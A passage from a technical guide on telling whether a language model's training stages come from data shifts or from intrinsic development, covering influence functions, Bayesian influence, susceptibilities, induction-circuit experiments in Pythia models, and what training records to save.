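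Earlier checkpoints can help decide. If the effect per web text was already rising at step 19,000, code cannot have started the rise. One can also score code at checkpoints from before it arrived. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula then estimates what an unused example would have done. If code would already have had a large effect at step 10,000, the model was ready for it long before it arrived. If the effect only becomes large near step 20,000, the model's state matters as well as the data. Each share is proportional to the learning rate, so the rate should be divided out of these comparisons whenever it changes.

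### Influence shifts on unchanging data too

Familiar kinds of data can gain or lose influence even when the data stream doesn't drift. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) found that general text contributes a lot early in training, whatever the downstream task, and that text close to the task dominates later. If specialised text becomes influential just after a shift, a researcher would need to know whether that would have happened without the shift.

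Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for such changes in 18 runs of the Pythia models, all trained on the Pile. They scored each text by how far its update moved the weights towards their final values. For a whole batch the score is

$$\lVert w_T-w_t\rVert^2-\lVert w_T-w_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

Texts about literature scored relatively well early in training, and scientific and technical texts did later. The researchers sampled 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas in every interval, so a changing mixture cannot have produced the pattern. When they used TracIn-style scores with the loss on one subject as the target, the pattern did not appear consistently, so it depends partly on the choice of target. The researchers do not claim that it is causal.

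They also tested how much accuracy is lost by using checkpoints instead of every step. In the smallest model, the approximate and exact scores correlated at 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000, but only at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The approximation is thus worst when the weights change fastest, which is often during a stage.

On a drifting stream, a score based on the final weights can also make early text look harmful only because of what came after it. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and an early batch moves it to 0.1. If the weight ends at 1, the batch scores $1-0.81=0.19$. If new data later pulls the weight to −1, the same batch scores $1-1.21=-0.21$.

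### What later training does to an early example

TracIn credits an example with the change at the step that used it. Later steps may erase that effect or amplify it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate instead how the final loss would differ if the run had skipped example $x$ at step $s$:

$$\ell(w'_T;z)-\ell(w_T;z)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_T;z)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(w_s;x).$$

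Here $w'_T$ is the final weights of the run without $x$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss at step $k$. A positive value means the example helped. Following an example's effect through later steps in this way is called unrolling.

The product in the middle can greatly shrink or amplify an example's effect. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each later step removes 1 per cent of the remaining effect, leaving 0.7 per cent after 500 steps. In a flat direction, the whole effect remains. If the curvature is negative and of the same size, the effect grows about 145-fold over those 500 steps. An example can therefore start a stage even if it barely changes the probe loss when the model trains on it.

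Wang, Song and colleagues also show that an early text about quantum computing, for example, loses influence if many similar texts follow it, because they would have taught the model much the same thing. The same text can therefore score differently depending on when it appears in training. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, average influence on the final loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. New data that arrives near the end of a run may therefore score highly just because it is recent, so it is fairer to compare it with old kinds of text from the same steps.

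*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, supports such calculations with a method called MAGIC, which backpropagates through the entire training process. To study a stage, one would end the calculation where the stage ends, since influence on the final model may have little to do with that stage.

### Why classical influence functions need a converged model

The oldest approach uses only the final model. Suppose training minimises $\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and every importance weight $\beta_i$ normally equals 1. The influence function is the rate at which a measured quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on a probe text, changes when one raises $\beta_i$ and retrains to the new minimum $w^*$:

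$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)=\frac{d\,\phi(w^*(\beta))}{d\beta_i}=-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

For example, a model with one weight trains on the losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w-3)^2/2$, so the minimum is at $w=2$ and the curvature of the sum is 2. If the probe loss is $(w-4)^2/2$, its gradient at $w=2$ is −2, and the second example's gradient is −1. The influence is $-(-2)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=-1$. The negative sign means that increasing the second example's importance lowers the probe loss. (TracIn uses the opposite sign.) Removing the example should then raise the probe loss by about 1. It actually rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in importance.

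At a checkpoint in the middle of training, the weights have not reached a minimum, so the shift of a distant minimum is a poor guide to the next thousand steps. The inverse Hessian also does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction, as is usual in neural networks, and it gives the wrong sign if the loss curves downwards. With a curvature of −2 in the example, the formula gives +1, although a step on the second training example would still lower the probe loss. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a constant to the Hessian to make every curvature positive, but the answer then depends on the constant.

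### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by measuring influence over a cloud of weights around the checkpoint. They sample weights as in the LLC estimate, but with $\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w)$ in place of $n\beta L_n(w)$, so that each example keeps its own importance weight. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over this cloud changes with $\beta_i$. Differentiating gives

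$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi)=\mathbb E[\phi]\,\mathbb E[\ell_i]-\mathbb E[\phi\,\ell_i]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi).$$

If the losses on two texts rise and fall together as the model's weights vary, their covariance is positive and the BIF is negative. Giving either text more weight in training would then lower the loss on the other. In the one-weight example without localisation, the BIF is −1.125, close to the classical −1. The difference of −0.125 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula leaves out.

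The researchers record the losses at each draw of the Langevin sampler. One set of draws gives the influence between all pairs of texts, or all pairs of tokens. Texts with highly variable losses can dominate a covariance, so the researchers often use the correlation instead. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 but no longer measures the size of an effect in nats.

The BIF is defined at any checkpoint, converged or not. But it describes how a sampled cloud would respond, and gradient descent may respond differently. The sampler can also drift towards lower loss, as it did in the LLC estimates.

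### Why influence can peak during a transition

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives a prediction from this covariance. Suppose the cloud covers two kinds of solution, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the mean losses of example $i$ in $U$ and in $V$. The mean in $U$ then lies $(1-\pi)d_i$ above the overall mean, and the mean in $V$ lies $\pi d_i$ below it. The same holds for a second example $j$, so the covariance between the two means is

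$$\pi(1-\pi)^2d_id_j+(1-\pi)\pi^2d_id_j=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_id_j .$$

This between-phase term adds to the average covariance within each kind of solution. It is largest when the two are equally likely.

If one example has mean losses of 3 in $U$ and 1 in $V$, and another has 2.5 and 1.5, the differences are 2 and 1. At an even split between $U$ and $V$, the term is $0.25\times2=0.5$. At 90 to 10, it is $0.09\times2=0.18$. The BIF is the negative covariance, so these terms contribute −0.5 and −0.18 to it, and a negative value means the examples help each other. If the covariance within both solutions were −0.1, the BIF would go from +0.1 before the transition to −0.4 in the middle and back to +0.1 afterward. The examples would hinder each other, then help, then hinder again, even though the data did not change.

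The peak is highest for examples on which the two solutions differ most, so it can show what changes in a transition but not what causes the change. Either new data or more training on the old data could change $\pi$ by making $V$ the better solution. The sampler also has to reach both solutions to detect the between-phase term, and short chains held close to a checkpoint may not reach both.

### Eight plants and animals

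The researchers tested these predictions on a two-layer linear network, simple enough for them to derive the influence by hand. The network learns 15 features of eight living things, separating animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally the individual species. During the first stage, training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. During the second, it hinders learning about the sparrow, because the network has to tell mammals from birds. The influence between a mammal and a bird peaks as the network's internal representations of the two groups separate.

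*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* checks whether the influence was real by comparing it with leave-one-out training. The researchers retrained the network without the dog and measured the loss on every other object throughout training. The BIF, the hand-derived influence and the leave-one-out differences followed a similar pattern. The researchers displayed the sampler settings that agreed best with leave-one-out, so part of the BIF's close match comes from selection. But the hand-derived influence does not depend on the sampler, and it supports the same conclusion.

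They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points of a 10,000-epoch run. Removal near epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning the cat, and removal near epoch 6,000 helped it most, which matched the low and high points of the BIF. The sensitive period for the sparrow came earlier. The researchers measured the loss only during each removal, so the experiment shows immediate effects but not whether the final network would differ. Even so, the result is unusually direct evidence that one example can have opposite effects depending on the state of the model.

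### Signed totals can hide a stage

Methods that add up influence over a whole run can miss a reversal like the dog's. If an example lowers a probe loss by 0.4 nats in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in the next, its total is a net reduction of 0.1, so it would look unimportant even though it mattered in both stages. The total is still a fair summary of the cumulative effect. To answer a question about a stage, one should keep separate totals for each period and, within each, separate helpful from harmful contributions.

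The choice of checkpoints matters for the same reason. When Pruthi and colleagues used an image classifier's scores to find examples they had deliberately mislabelled, scores from the 30th checkpoint put more deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while scores from the 150th put more trucks there. In the digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last one did. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling rapidly. On a stream, this means saving checkpoints often around the shift and the suspected stage.

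### Induction in a small Pythia model

For language models, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* sorts tokens into classes by role, such as opening brackets, word endings, or tokens that repeat an earlier pair and so allow induction. It then averages the correlation version of the BIF over pairs of tokens from each combination of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, the influence between induction tokens changed direction at about step 128. It then strengthened for roughly 30,000 steps before declining. Earlier research on the Pythia models found that the induction circuit itself followed a similar course. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere, as the model learned to tell them apart. The stream was stationary throughout, so none of these changes required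 a shift in the data distribution.

The timing of the turn is only approximate. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 64, 128, 256 and 512, then every thousand steps. The researchers therefore trained a Pythia-14M from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They probed it with sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Different sequences shared no tokens, so the repetition was the only thing they had in common.

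The correlation between losses in the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while it hardly changed for the other halves. The paper describes this as a rise in influence, which is easy to misread because, by the definition above, a rising correlation makes the BIF more negative, meaning more helpful.

A standard score for induction heads, based on where the heads attend, began to rise just before the correlation did. The two independent measurements therefore place the circuit's formation at about the same time, though influence gave no early warning. The influence measurement shows when a text with repetition would have begun to help with other repetition. It doesn't show which texts built the circuit, because the model never trained on the random sequences. A separate experiment, in which the researchers gave repetitive patterns extra weight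 at different times, belongs with predictions about the data mixture.

### Which data should drive the sampler?

Estimating a BIF requires the suspected training examples, the probe, and a third set of texts whose gradients guide the sampler. The training distribution is the obvious choice for the third set when the stream is stationary. On a changing stream, the choice of this set can alter the estimate even if the weights are frozen.

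The linear model $y=ax_1+bx_2$ from earlier has $x_2=0$ throughout the old data. Suppose two new examples each have a loss gradient of 2 with respect to $b$ and 0 with respect to $a$. If the sampler uses old data, only the localisation constrains $b$. At $\gamma=100$, the variance of $b$ is 0.01, and the BIF between the two examples is about $-2\times2\times0.01=-0.04$. If the sampler uses new data instead, with $n\beta=100$ and a curvature of 1 in $b$, the variance falls to 0.005 and the BIF becomes about −0.02. The model is the same in both cases, so this is a measurement change.

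Researchers should therefore use the same sampling data for every checkpoint, and repeat the estimate with old and with new data. The classical method needs the same precaution, since its scores also depend on the data used to approximate the Hessian, as Kreer and colleagues note.

For a text already in training, the BIF describes the effect of a small increase in its importance from 1. A text that has not yet entered the stream starts at an importance of 0, so the relevant derivative for data about to arrive is the one at 0, which describes the effect of first introducing the text.

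### What it costs

The BIF requires computing the loss on every text at every draw of the sampler. In one comparison, Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws to measure the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 prompts. That takes 836,000 loss evaluations for one checkpoint, and would take about 129 million for all 154 published checkpoints of a Pythia model.

The leading classical approximation, EK-FAC, simplifies the Hessian layer by layer and must fit this simplified version before scoring anything. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the fit took up 41 gibibytes of disk, and each further checkpoint would need its own. The BIF was about a hundred times faster on the largest models in this comparison. EK-FAC becomes more efficient with many texts and prompts because it can reuse the fit, and EK-FAC was about five times faster on a small image network. For a suspected stage, it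 is reasonable to sample a few hundred texts per source and period and use the computing time for more checkpoints.

### How accurate are the scores?

The most common test is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data. For each subset, one adds up the scores of the included examples to predict the loss after retraining. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across subsets is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

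In image classification, Kreer and colleagues found that the BIF and EK-FAC scored about equally well, and better than two simpler methods. But the results varied so much with the random seed that the researchers questioned either the LDS or the ability of influence functions to capture the effect of single examples. When they fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M, on Wikipedia texts, the BIF scored only 0.110, even with the best settings from a wide search. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and a bare dot product of gradients, essentially TracIn at one checkpoint, scored 0.198. The standard deviations were all above 0.1.

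These scores are low, and they are for the same model in which researchers traced induction with the BIF. They don't refute that result, because averages over whole classes of tokens can be reliable even when the scores of individual texts are not. But they are a good reason not to attribute a stage to the ten top-ranked texts.

Testing single examples takes a lot of training. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, because each effect is small compared with the variation between seeds. The noise is worse when the model also shapes its own stream, so *RL-IF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, removes 4,096 samples at once and lets each retrained agent collect its later data afresh. It repeats this 32 times for each of 100 subsets.

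Repetition in the data also makes attribution harder. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied one property of a text collection at a time and found that redundant texts and distractors both lower attribution accuracy. News streams contain plenty of both. Pruthi and colleagues had already pointed out that deleting one of several copies may change nothing, even though the copies together are influential.

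Interactions are a more basic obstacle, because most methods assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the LDS assesses only such additive scores. Suppose a skill requires one of two code sources and one of two prose sources. Only four of the six possible pairs of sources produce the skill, but by symmetry every source gets the same score, so the sum predicts the same result for all six pairs. Additive attribution would therefore miss this combined effect, which a crossed experiment can reveal.

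A small removal test can at least check a ranking for the stage in question. Two branches start from a checkpoint before the stage. One trains without the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the new texts, the other without a random 1 per cent, and both replace the missing texts with others from the new source. If the stage comes later in the first branch, by more than the variation between repeated runs, the ranking has identified texts that affect its timing. Similar texts in the old stream might still have produced the stage eventually, and only a branch trained on the old data can test that.

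## Predict the effect of a change in the data mixture

Attribution works backwards from a change in the model to the texts that caused it. Developers usually know in advance when a new source will enter the stream, so a researcher can also predict the model's response and check the prediction later. *Susceptibilities* make such predictions possible. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes with a weak applied magnetic field. A neural network's susceptibility is the rate at which an internal measurement changes with a small change in the data mixture.

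### Mixing in a little of a new source

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start from the training distribution $q$ and mix in a share $h$ of a probe distribution $q'$, such as program code:

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q' .$$

(Here $h$ is a share of the data, not the curvature of earlier sections.) They then take any function $\phi(w)$ of the weights and average it over a cloud of weights around the checkpoint, sampled as for the LLC but with the loss on $q_h$. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the first of the new data comes in:

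$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\Delta L\big),\qquad \Delta L(w)=L(w,q')-L(w,q).$$

The covariance appears because the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L(w,q_h))$ times the localisation term. A small $h$ multiplies that probability by about $1-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$, so weights that suit the new data relatively well become more common among the samples. Samples drawn on the old data are therefore enough to predict the response. The formula has the same form as the BIF, but $\phi$ can now describe a part of the model.

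Baker and colleagues study an attention head by letting $\phi$ be the rise in the old loss when only that head's weights vary. The head's weight-refined LLC estimate is $n\beta$ times the average of $\phi$ at $h=0$.

Suppose that a component has one weight $v$, with the loss $v^2/2$ on old data and $2v^2$ on new data, and that $n\beta=\gamma=100$. The samples have variance 1/200, so

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\tfrac12v^2,\tfrac32v^2\big)=-\tfrac34\cdot 2\cdot\Big(\tfrac1{200}\Big)^2=-0.0000375 .$$

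Multiplying by $(n\beta)^2$ converts this to the scale of the LLC estimate and gives a rate of −0.375. A mixture with 10 per cent new data should therefore lower the measurement from 0.25 to 0.2125. The exact value is 0.217.

The new data constrains the weight more tightly, so the data-refined LLC estimate would rise from 0.25 to 0.283. The susceptibility is nevertheless negative because $\phi$ still measures the old loss, which varies less when the cloud is tighter. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but a negative value does not mean that the data-refined LLC will fall.

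### Two heads and two sources

With several components and several sources, Wang and Murfet write

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh ,$$

where $\mu$ lists the internal measurements, $dh$ lists the changes in each source's share, and $\chi$ has a row for each component and a column for each source. They absorb the factors of $n\beta$ into $\chi$. Suppose a developer adds 5 per cent code and 2 per cent legal text, and the susceptibilities of heads A and B are as follows:

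$$
\begin{pmatrix}d\mu_A\\ d\mu_B\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}-6&1\\ 2&-3\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\ 0.02\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}-0.28\\ 0.04\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Head A's measurement should fall clearly and head B's should rise slightly. The same equations can also be used to find a data change that would produce a desired effect. To lower A's measurement by 0.30 and leave B's unchanged, the developer would add about 5.6 per cent code and 3.75 per cent legal text. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. When many changes to the mixture would produce the desired effect, they choose the smallest. Some effects are impossible to produce. For example, if every source moved A and B by equal amounts, no mixture could change the difference between them.

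### Responses in a small language model

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the two-layer model in which Hoogland and colleagues had marked the stages LM1 to LM5. They covered 29 checkpoints, all 16 heads and more than a dozen kinds of text, which took about 200 GPU hours. They mixed in each kind separately at 10 per cent, because a checkpoint may be far from a minimum of the loss on very different text. However, the loss on each mixture differs from the old loss by exactly a tenth of $\Delta L$, so the smaller share only divides the covariance by ten and does not make a prediction for a large shift more reliable.

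They also computed the susceptibility for single tokens in context. A negative value means that variations in a head which raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The first direction, in which all heads responded alike, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second direction accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs, each with a different seed. The informative part of a prediction may therefore lie in small differences between heads.

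It is less certain that the sign of a susceptibility shows whether a head predicts or suppresses a token. In a comparison of two heads on two datasets, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much its loss rose when the researchers ablated the head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means that ablation does not confirm which tokens a head predicts or suppresses.

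A source's name can also be misleading. Head 0:1 responded unusually strongly to code, and its total over tokens was much more negative than head 0:0's. Nearly 30 per cent of that difference came from a stronger response to the space token, which is common in code because programmers indent their lines. A prediction about code may therefore be partly a prediction about spaces, and other text with the same layout might produce a similar response.

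### The response changes while the data stays the same

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked this model's token susceptibilities through training. At step 900, the heads responded to different kinds of token in nearly the same way. Their responses changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, and induction tokens separated from the others as the induction circuit formed. The paper plots the responses with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions and can distort large distances. But the averages for each kind of token, which do not depend on UMAP, changed over the same period, and three more seeds developed similarly.

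The data distribution was fixed throughout, so the predicted effect of adding the same text would have differed between steps only because the model had developed. Predicting the effect of a data shift at step 9,000 requires susceptibilities measured just before that step.

The UMAP plots also showed a "spacing fin", a structure that sorts space tokens by how many other space tokens come directly before them. When Wang and Murfet retrained the model on text with shortened runs of spaces, the fin lost its coherence. When they instead trained a model on text with half of the closing curly brackets replaced by runs of up to 50, a similar fin appeared for brackets. They measured the first effect on the original text, so a change in the measuring data cannot explain it. For the second, they measured the new model on the modified text and the original model on ordinary text, so part of the bracket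 fin may come from the change in measuring data. Measuring the original model on the modified text would show how much.

### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet then used susceptibilities to choose an intervention. They computed susceptibilities for a large sample of tokens in the original trained model and scored each token along the second principal direction. Tokens with strongly negative scores were mostly part of induction patterns, such as the later mentions of a rare biological term. They multiplied the training loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the weight at 1 for tokens with positive scores, and interpolated the weight for tokens in between. They trained four models with each setting.

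Susceptibilities take a lot of compute to calculate, so there was only enough scored text for about 4,000 steps, and it was repeated for runs of up to 20,000. The models with a multiplier of 1 trained on the same repeated text, which makes them a better control than the original run.

With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the standard measure for induction heads. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The paper gives variance figures for one seed per setting, in which the second principal direction accounted for 3.0 per cent of the variance in the control and 1.0 per cent with a multiplier of 0.

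Setting the multiplier to 0 also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted. This setting also had the highest test loss of the four. No setting reweighted an equal number of random tokens, so some of the change in timing could have come from reweighting itself. However, a general disturbance would not easily explain why suppression and amplification had opposite effects.

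The result is strong evidence that the data affects whether and when the circuit forms. It is weaker evidence that one can predict a model's response to a coming shift, because the scores came from a model that already had the circuit. Someone watching a new stream would have to predict the response before the circuit existed.

### A right outcome from a partly wrong prediction

In the bracket task from the LLC section, a model could learn to check nesting or just to compare the counts of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet computed the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models to find examples that distinguish the two solutions. They compared the three models that had most clearly learned nesting with the three that had most clearly learned counting.

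The strings that should most raise the LLC of the nesting solution were nearly correct, with two extra closing brackets at the end. Many of the strings that should raise the LLC of the counting solution had two more brackets of one kind than the other. The researchers generated more strings of each type, built a modified training set from each, and trained 100 new models on each of the three sets. They tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, which a nesting model rejects and a counting model accepts.

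| Training set | Predicted effect | Mean accuracy on the test strings | LLC on the modified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" strings | More counting | 0.004 | Rose for nesting models, as predicted |
| More "almost equal" strings | More nesting | 0.497 | Fell for all, most for nesting models |

Both modified sets shifted the models' behaviour in the predicted direction, but the last LLC prediction was wrong. The added strings were expected to make the counting solution more complex, and instead they made the nesting solution simpler. Either change favours nesting, so the behaviour alone would have suggested that every prediction was correct.

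Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear estimate. The sizes fit this explanation, since the "almost nested" strings made up about 18 per cent of one training set and the "almost equal" strings made up more than a third of the other. Two cases are too few to establish where the linear estimate fails, but they are a good reason to check the model's internal response as well as its behaviour.

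### The same data helps or hinders at different times

Wang and Murfet changed the weighting from the start of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tested whether timing matters. The researchers trained a 3-million-weight transformer on the Pile for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for only 500 of those steps. The paper reports five such runs but lists six windows, which begin at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. A control run had no extra weighting. All runs shared the same initial weights and data order.

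The control run formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed their formation or disrupted it altogether. Extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect on the timing. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction score rose sharply during the intervention, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

In the control run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then much faster, which means that learning one induction pattern increasingly helped with others. The extra weight delayed the circuit when the BIF was still relatively high and accelerated it when the BIF was falling quickly. This correspondence is useful because the control run had received no extra weighting.

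The researchers attribute the differences strictly to the timing of the intervention, since everything else was the same. That claim is too strong if, as it appears, they ran each window only once, because some of the differences between windows may be due to chance. Repeating each window with several seeds, and giving extra weight to random tokens in the same windows, would show how much.

The early delays seem to conflict with Wang and Murfet's result, where a multiplier of 4 from the beginning accelerated the circuit. The later benefit of continuous weighting may have outweighed the early harm. The results may also differ because one experiment selected tokens by susceptibility and the other by whether a pair of tokens had occurred before. Comparing a run with extra weight only after step 4,000 to one with extra weight throughout would test the first explanation.

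### Timing and readiness

These experiments make it hard to call the induction circuit either purely data-driven or purely intrinsic. It forms on the unchanged Pile, so it is intrinsic relative to that distribution. But it almost disappears when induction patterns lose their weight in training. Giving those patterns extra weight can make the circuit form about 2,000 steps earlier, and that earlier timing is shift-induced.

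The size and direction of that effect depend on the model's state, so the data and the state interact. The same extra weight hindered the model near the start of training and helped it a few thousand steps later. There is therefore no single answer to how much induction patterns accelerate the circuit. The data can set the timing of a transition, but only if the model's state allows it to respond.

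### A proposed test for a known shift

Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data during training but have so far made only one-off changes at the start. The test proposed below for streams is to predict which heads a known shift will affect, and in which direction.

Shortly before the shift, the researcher computes $\chi$ for the incoming source, multiplies it by the planned change in the mixture and records the prediction. For a second estimate, the researcher samples around the same frozen checkpoint using the full new mixture. Neither estimate requires training, and comparing them shows whether the linear formula holds for a shift of that size.

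After the shift, the researcher measures each head in the stream run and in an old-data branch, using the same old data to sample around both. Sampling around the stream run with new data would produce some of the predicted response even if training had changed nothing, as the frozen checkpoint demonstrates. In this invented example, the figures are changes from the checkpoint before the shift:

| Head | Linear prediction | Frozen checkpoint, new mixture | Stream run | Old-data branch | Stream minus branch |
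|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

After subtracting the intrinsic change, the signs and order of the three heads match the prediction. This intrinsic change is a fall of 0.6, which all three heads would have shown on the old data. In the stream run alone, the prediction looks wrong for head B, which fell instead of rising.

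The predicted and observed changes need not match in size, because the sampler's $n\beta$, which was 30 in these language-model experiments, has no fixed relation to the number of training steps since the shift, and the theory does not predict how far the trained weights should have moved by then. Comparing the ranking of the heads, after subtracting the average response they share, is safer. A prediction for a source that did not enter the stream, such as legal text, is a useful control. If it matches the outcome equally well, the test has not detected anything specific to the new source.

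The cost depends on the number of heads. Baker and colleagues report spending about \$2,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and \$5,000 on one of a model with 1.4 billion, with all 384 heads included. They expect that a subset of heads would often be enough. The predictions can also cover narrower categories than "code" or "law". *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found that the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M formed interpretable clusters, including separate ones for natural language, mathematics and code-like syntax.

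### Reading a mismatch

Without an old-data branch, a mismatch may be due to intrinsic development, as it was for head B. If there is a branch, the frozen checkpoint helps distinguish between two other causes.

If the linear prediction disagrees with the samples from the full new mixture, the shift is too large for a linear estimate. A researcher can then use the samples as the prediction, or divide the shift into smaller steps and recompute $\chi$ after each. In the one-weight example, the linear prediction for replacing all the old data is −0.125, although the quantity cannot be negative and its exact value is 0.10.

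If those two estimates agree but training moves the heads differently, the likely cause is the difference between Bayesian theory and gradient training. The theory describes a distribution over weights that has fully adjusted to the new mixture, whereas an optimiser follows a single path and may not have had time to adjust. Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis that their experiments support but do not prove. Poor sampling, which Baker and colleagues consider the method's main limitation, could produce the same mismatch, so the sampler settings are worth varying here too.

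The gap probably matters most when a training stage creates new structure, such as a circuit. The samples stay close to the old checkpoint, but the model may move to a region the samples never reached as it forms the circuit. The test is therefore better suited to predicting how a shift in the data mixture will change existing heads than to predicting a major reorganisation.

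## Carry out a full diagnosis

Most of these tests still work long after a training run has ended, if its developers saved the right material during the run. Most of the items below are hard or impossible to recover later.

| What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The identity, source and date of every text in every batch | Attribution, and an exact date for each shift |
| Held-out texts from every source, fixed before training | Fixed probes and refined LLCs |
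| Fresh text from the old mixture, kept out of the stream | Old-data branches |
| The optimiser state along with the weights | Branches that continue exactly where the run was |
| Separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order | Repeated and crossed runs |
| Learning rate, batch size and text length at every step | Checks on whether the schedule caused a change |
| The loss at every step, including discarded attempts | Comparison of a change with spikes and restarts |

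A record of the mixture's proportions does not show which texts arrived when, but developers don't have to list every text to record this. *OLMo numpy pipeline*, from the open language-model training library MaxText, describes a data loader in which the random seed, the section of the data and the step number fully determine each training sequence. Anyone who has these can rebuild the order. MaxText also computes a fingerprint from the data files, the tokeniser and the sequence length, because a change in any of them would give a resumed run different batches without warning.

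Logs and checkpoints can also be lost. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that an online tracking service no longer returned the record of one run, which left only 74 loss values from after step 19,000. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the checkpoint at step 3,009 was unreadable, so the next phase had to start from step 2,909. Keeping a second copy of the logs and loading each checkpoint once after saving it can reduce these risks.

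The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, or roughly 4,800 steps for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model. That may be enough to find the order in which models acquire skills, but a change 2,000 steps after a data shift could fall between the same two checkpoints as the shift. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, kept permanent checkpoints of its 8-billion-weight model only every 20,000 steps and deleted the more frequent temporary ones.

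A reasonable plan is to save the weights every 1,000 steps, and every 100 steps around a planned shift. For a model with a billion weights at 4 bytes each, 200 checkpoints take 800 gigabytes. Saving Adam's two running averages adds 8 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 160 gigabytes if the developers save them at 20 of the checkpoints. For unplanned shifts, the developers can keep temporary checkpoints until someone has looked at the curves. For planned shifts, they can also record beforehand which heads should respond, based on the susceptibilities.

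### An invented run

The run in this example is invented. A small language model with 16 attention heads trains for 100,000 steps, each on 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Code makes up 10 per cent of the stream until step 50,000 and 40 per cent after that, and the rest is web text. The learning rate is constant from step 2,000 to step 80,000.

At step 52,000, the model's in-context advantage (how much lower its loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th) jumps from 0.30 to 0.45 nats, and its LLC jumps from 60 to 82. The reference distribution is the old mixture, so we need to find out whether these changes would also have happened with 10 per cent code.

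The cost of each test is easiest to compare in training steps:

| Test | Amount of work | Cost in training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | 3,000 texts at 200 checkpoints | 200 |
| Refined LLCs | 16 heads, two kinds of text, four checkpoints | 2,560 |
| Attribution | 20,000 texts at ten checkpoints | At least 200 |
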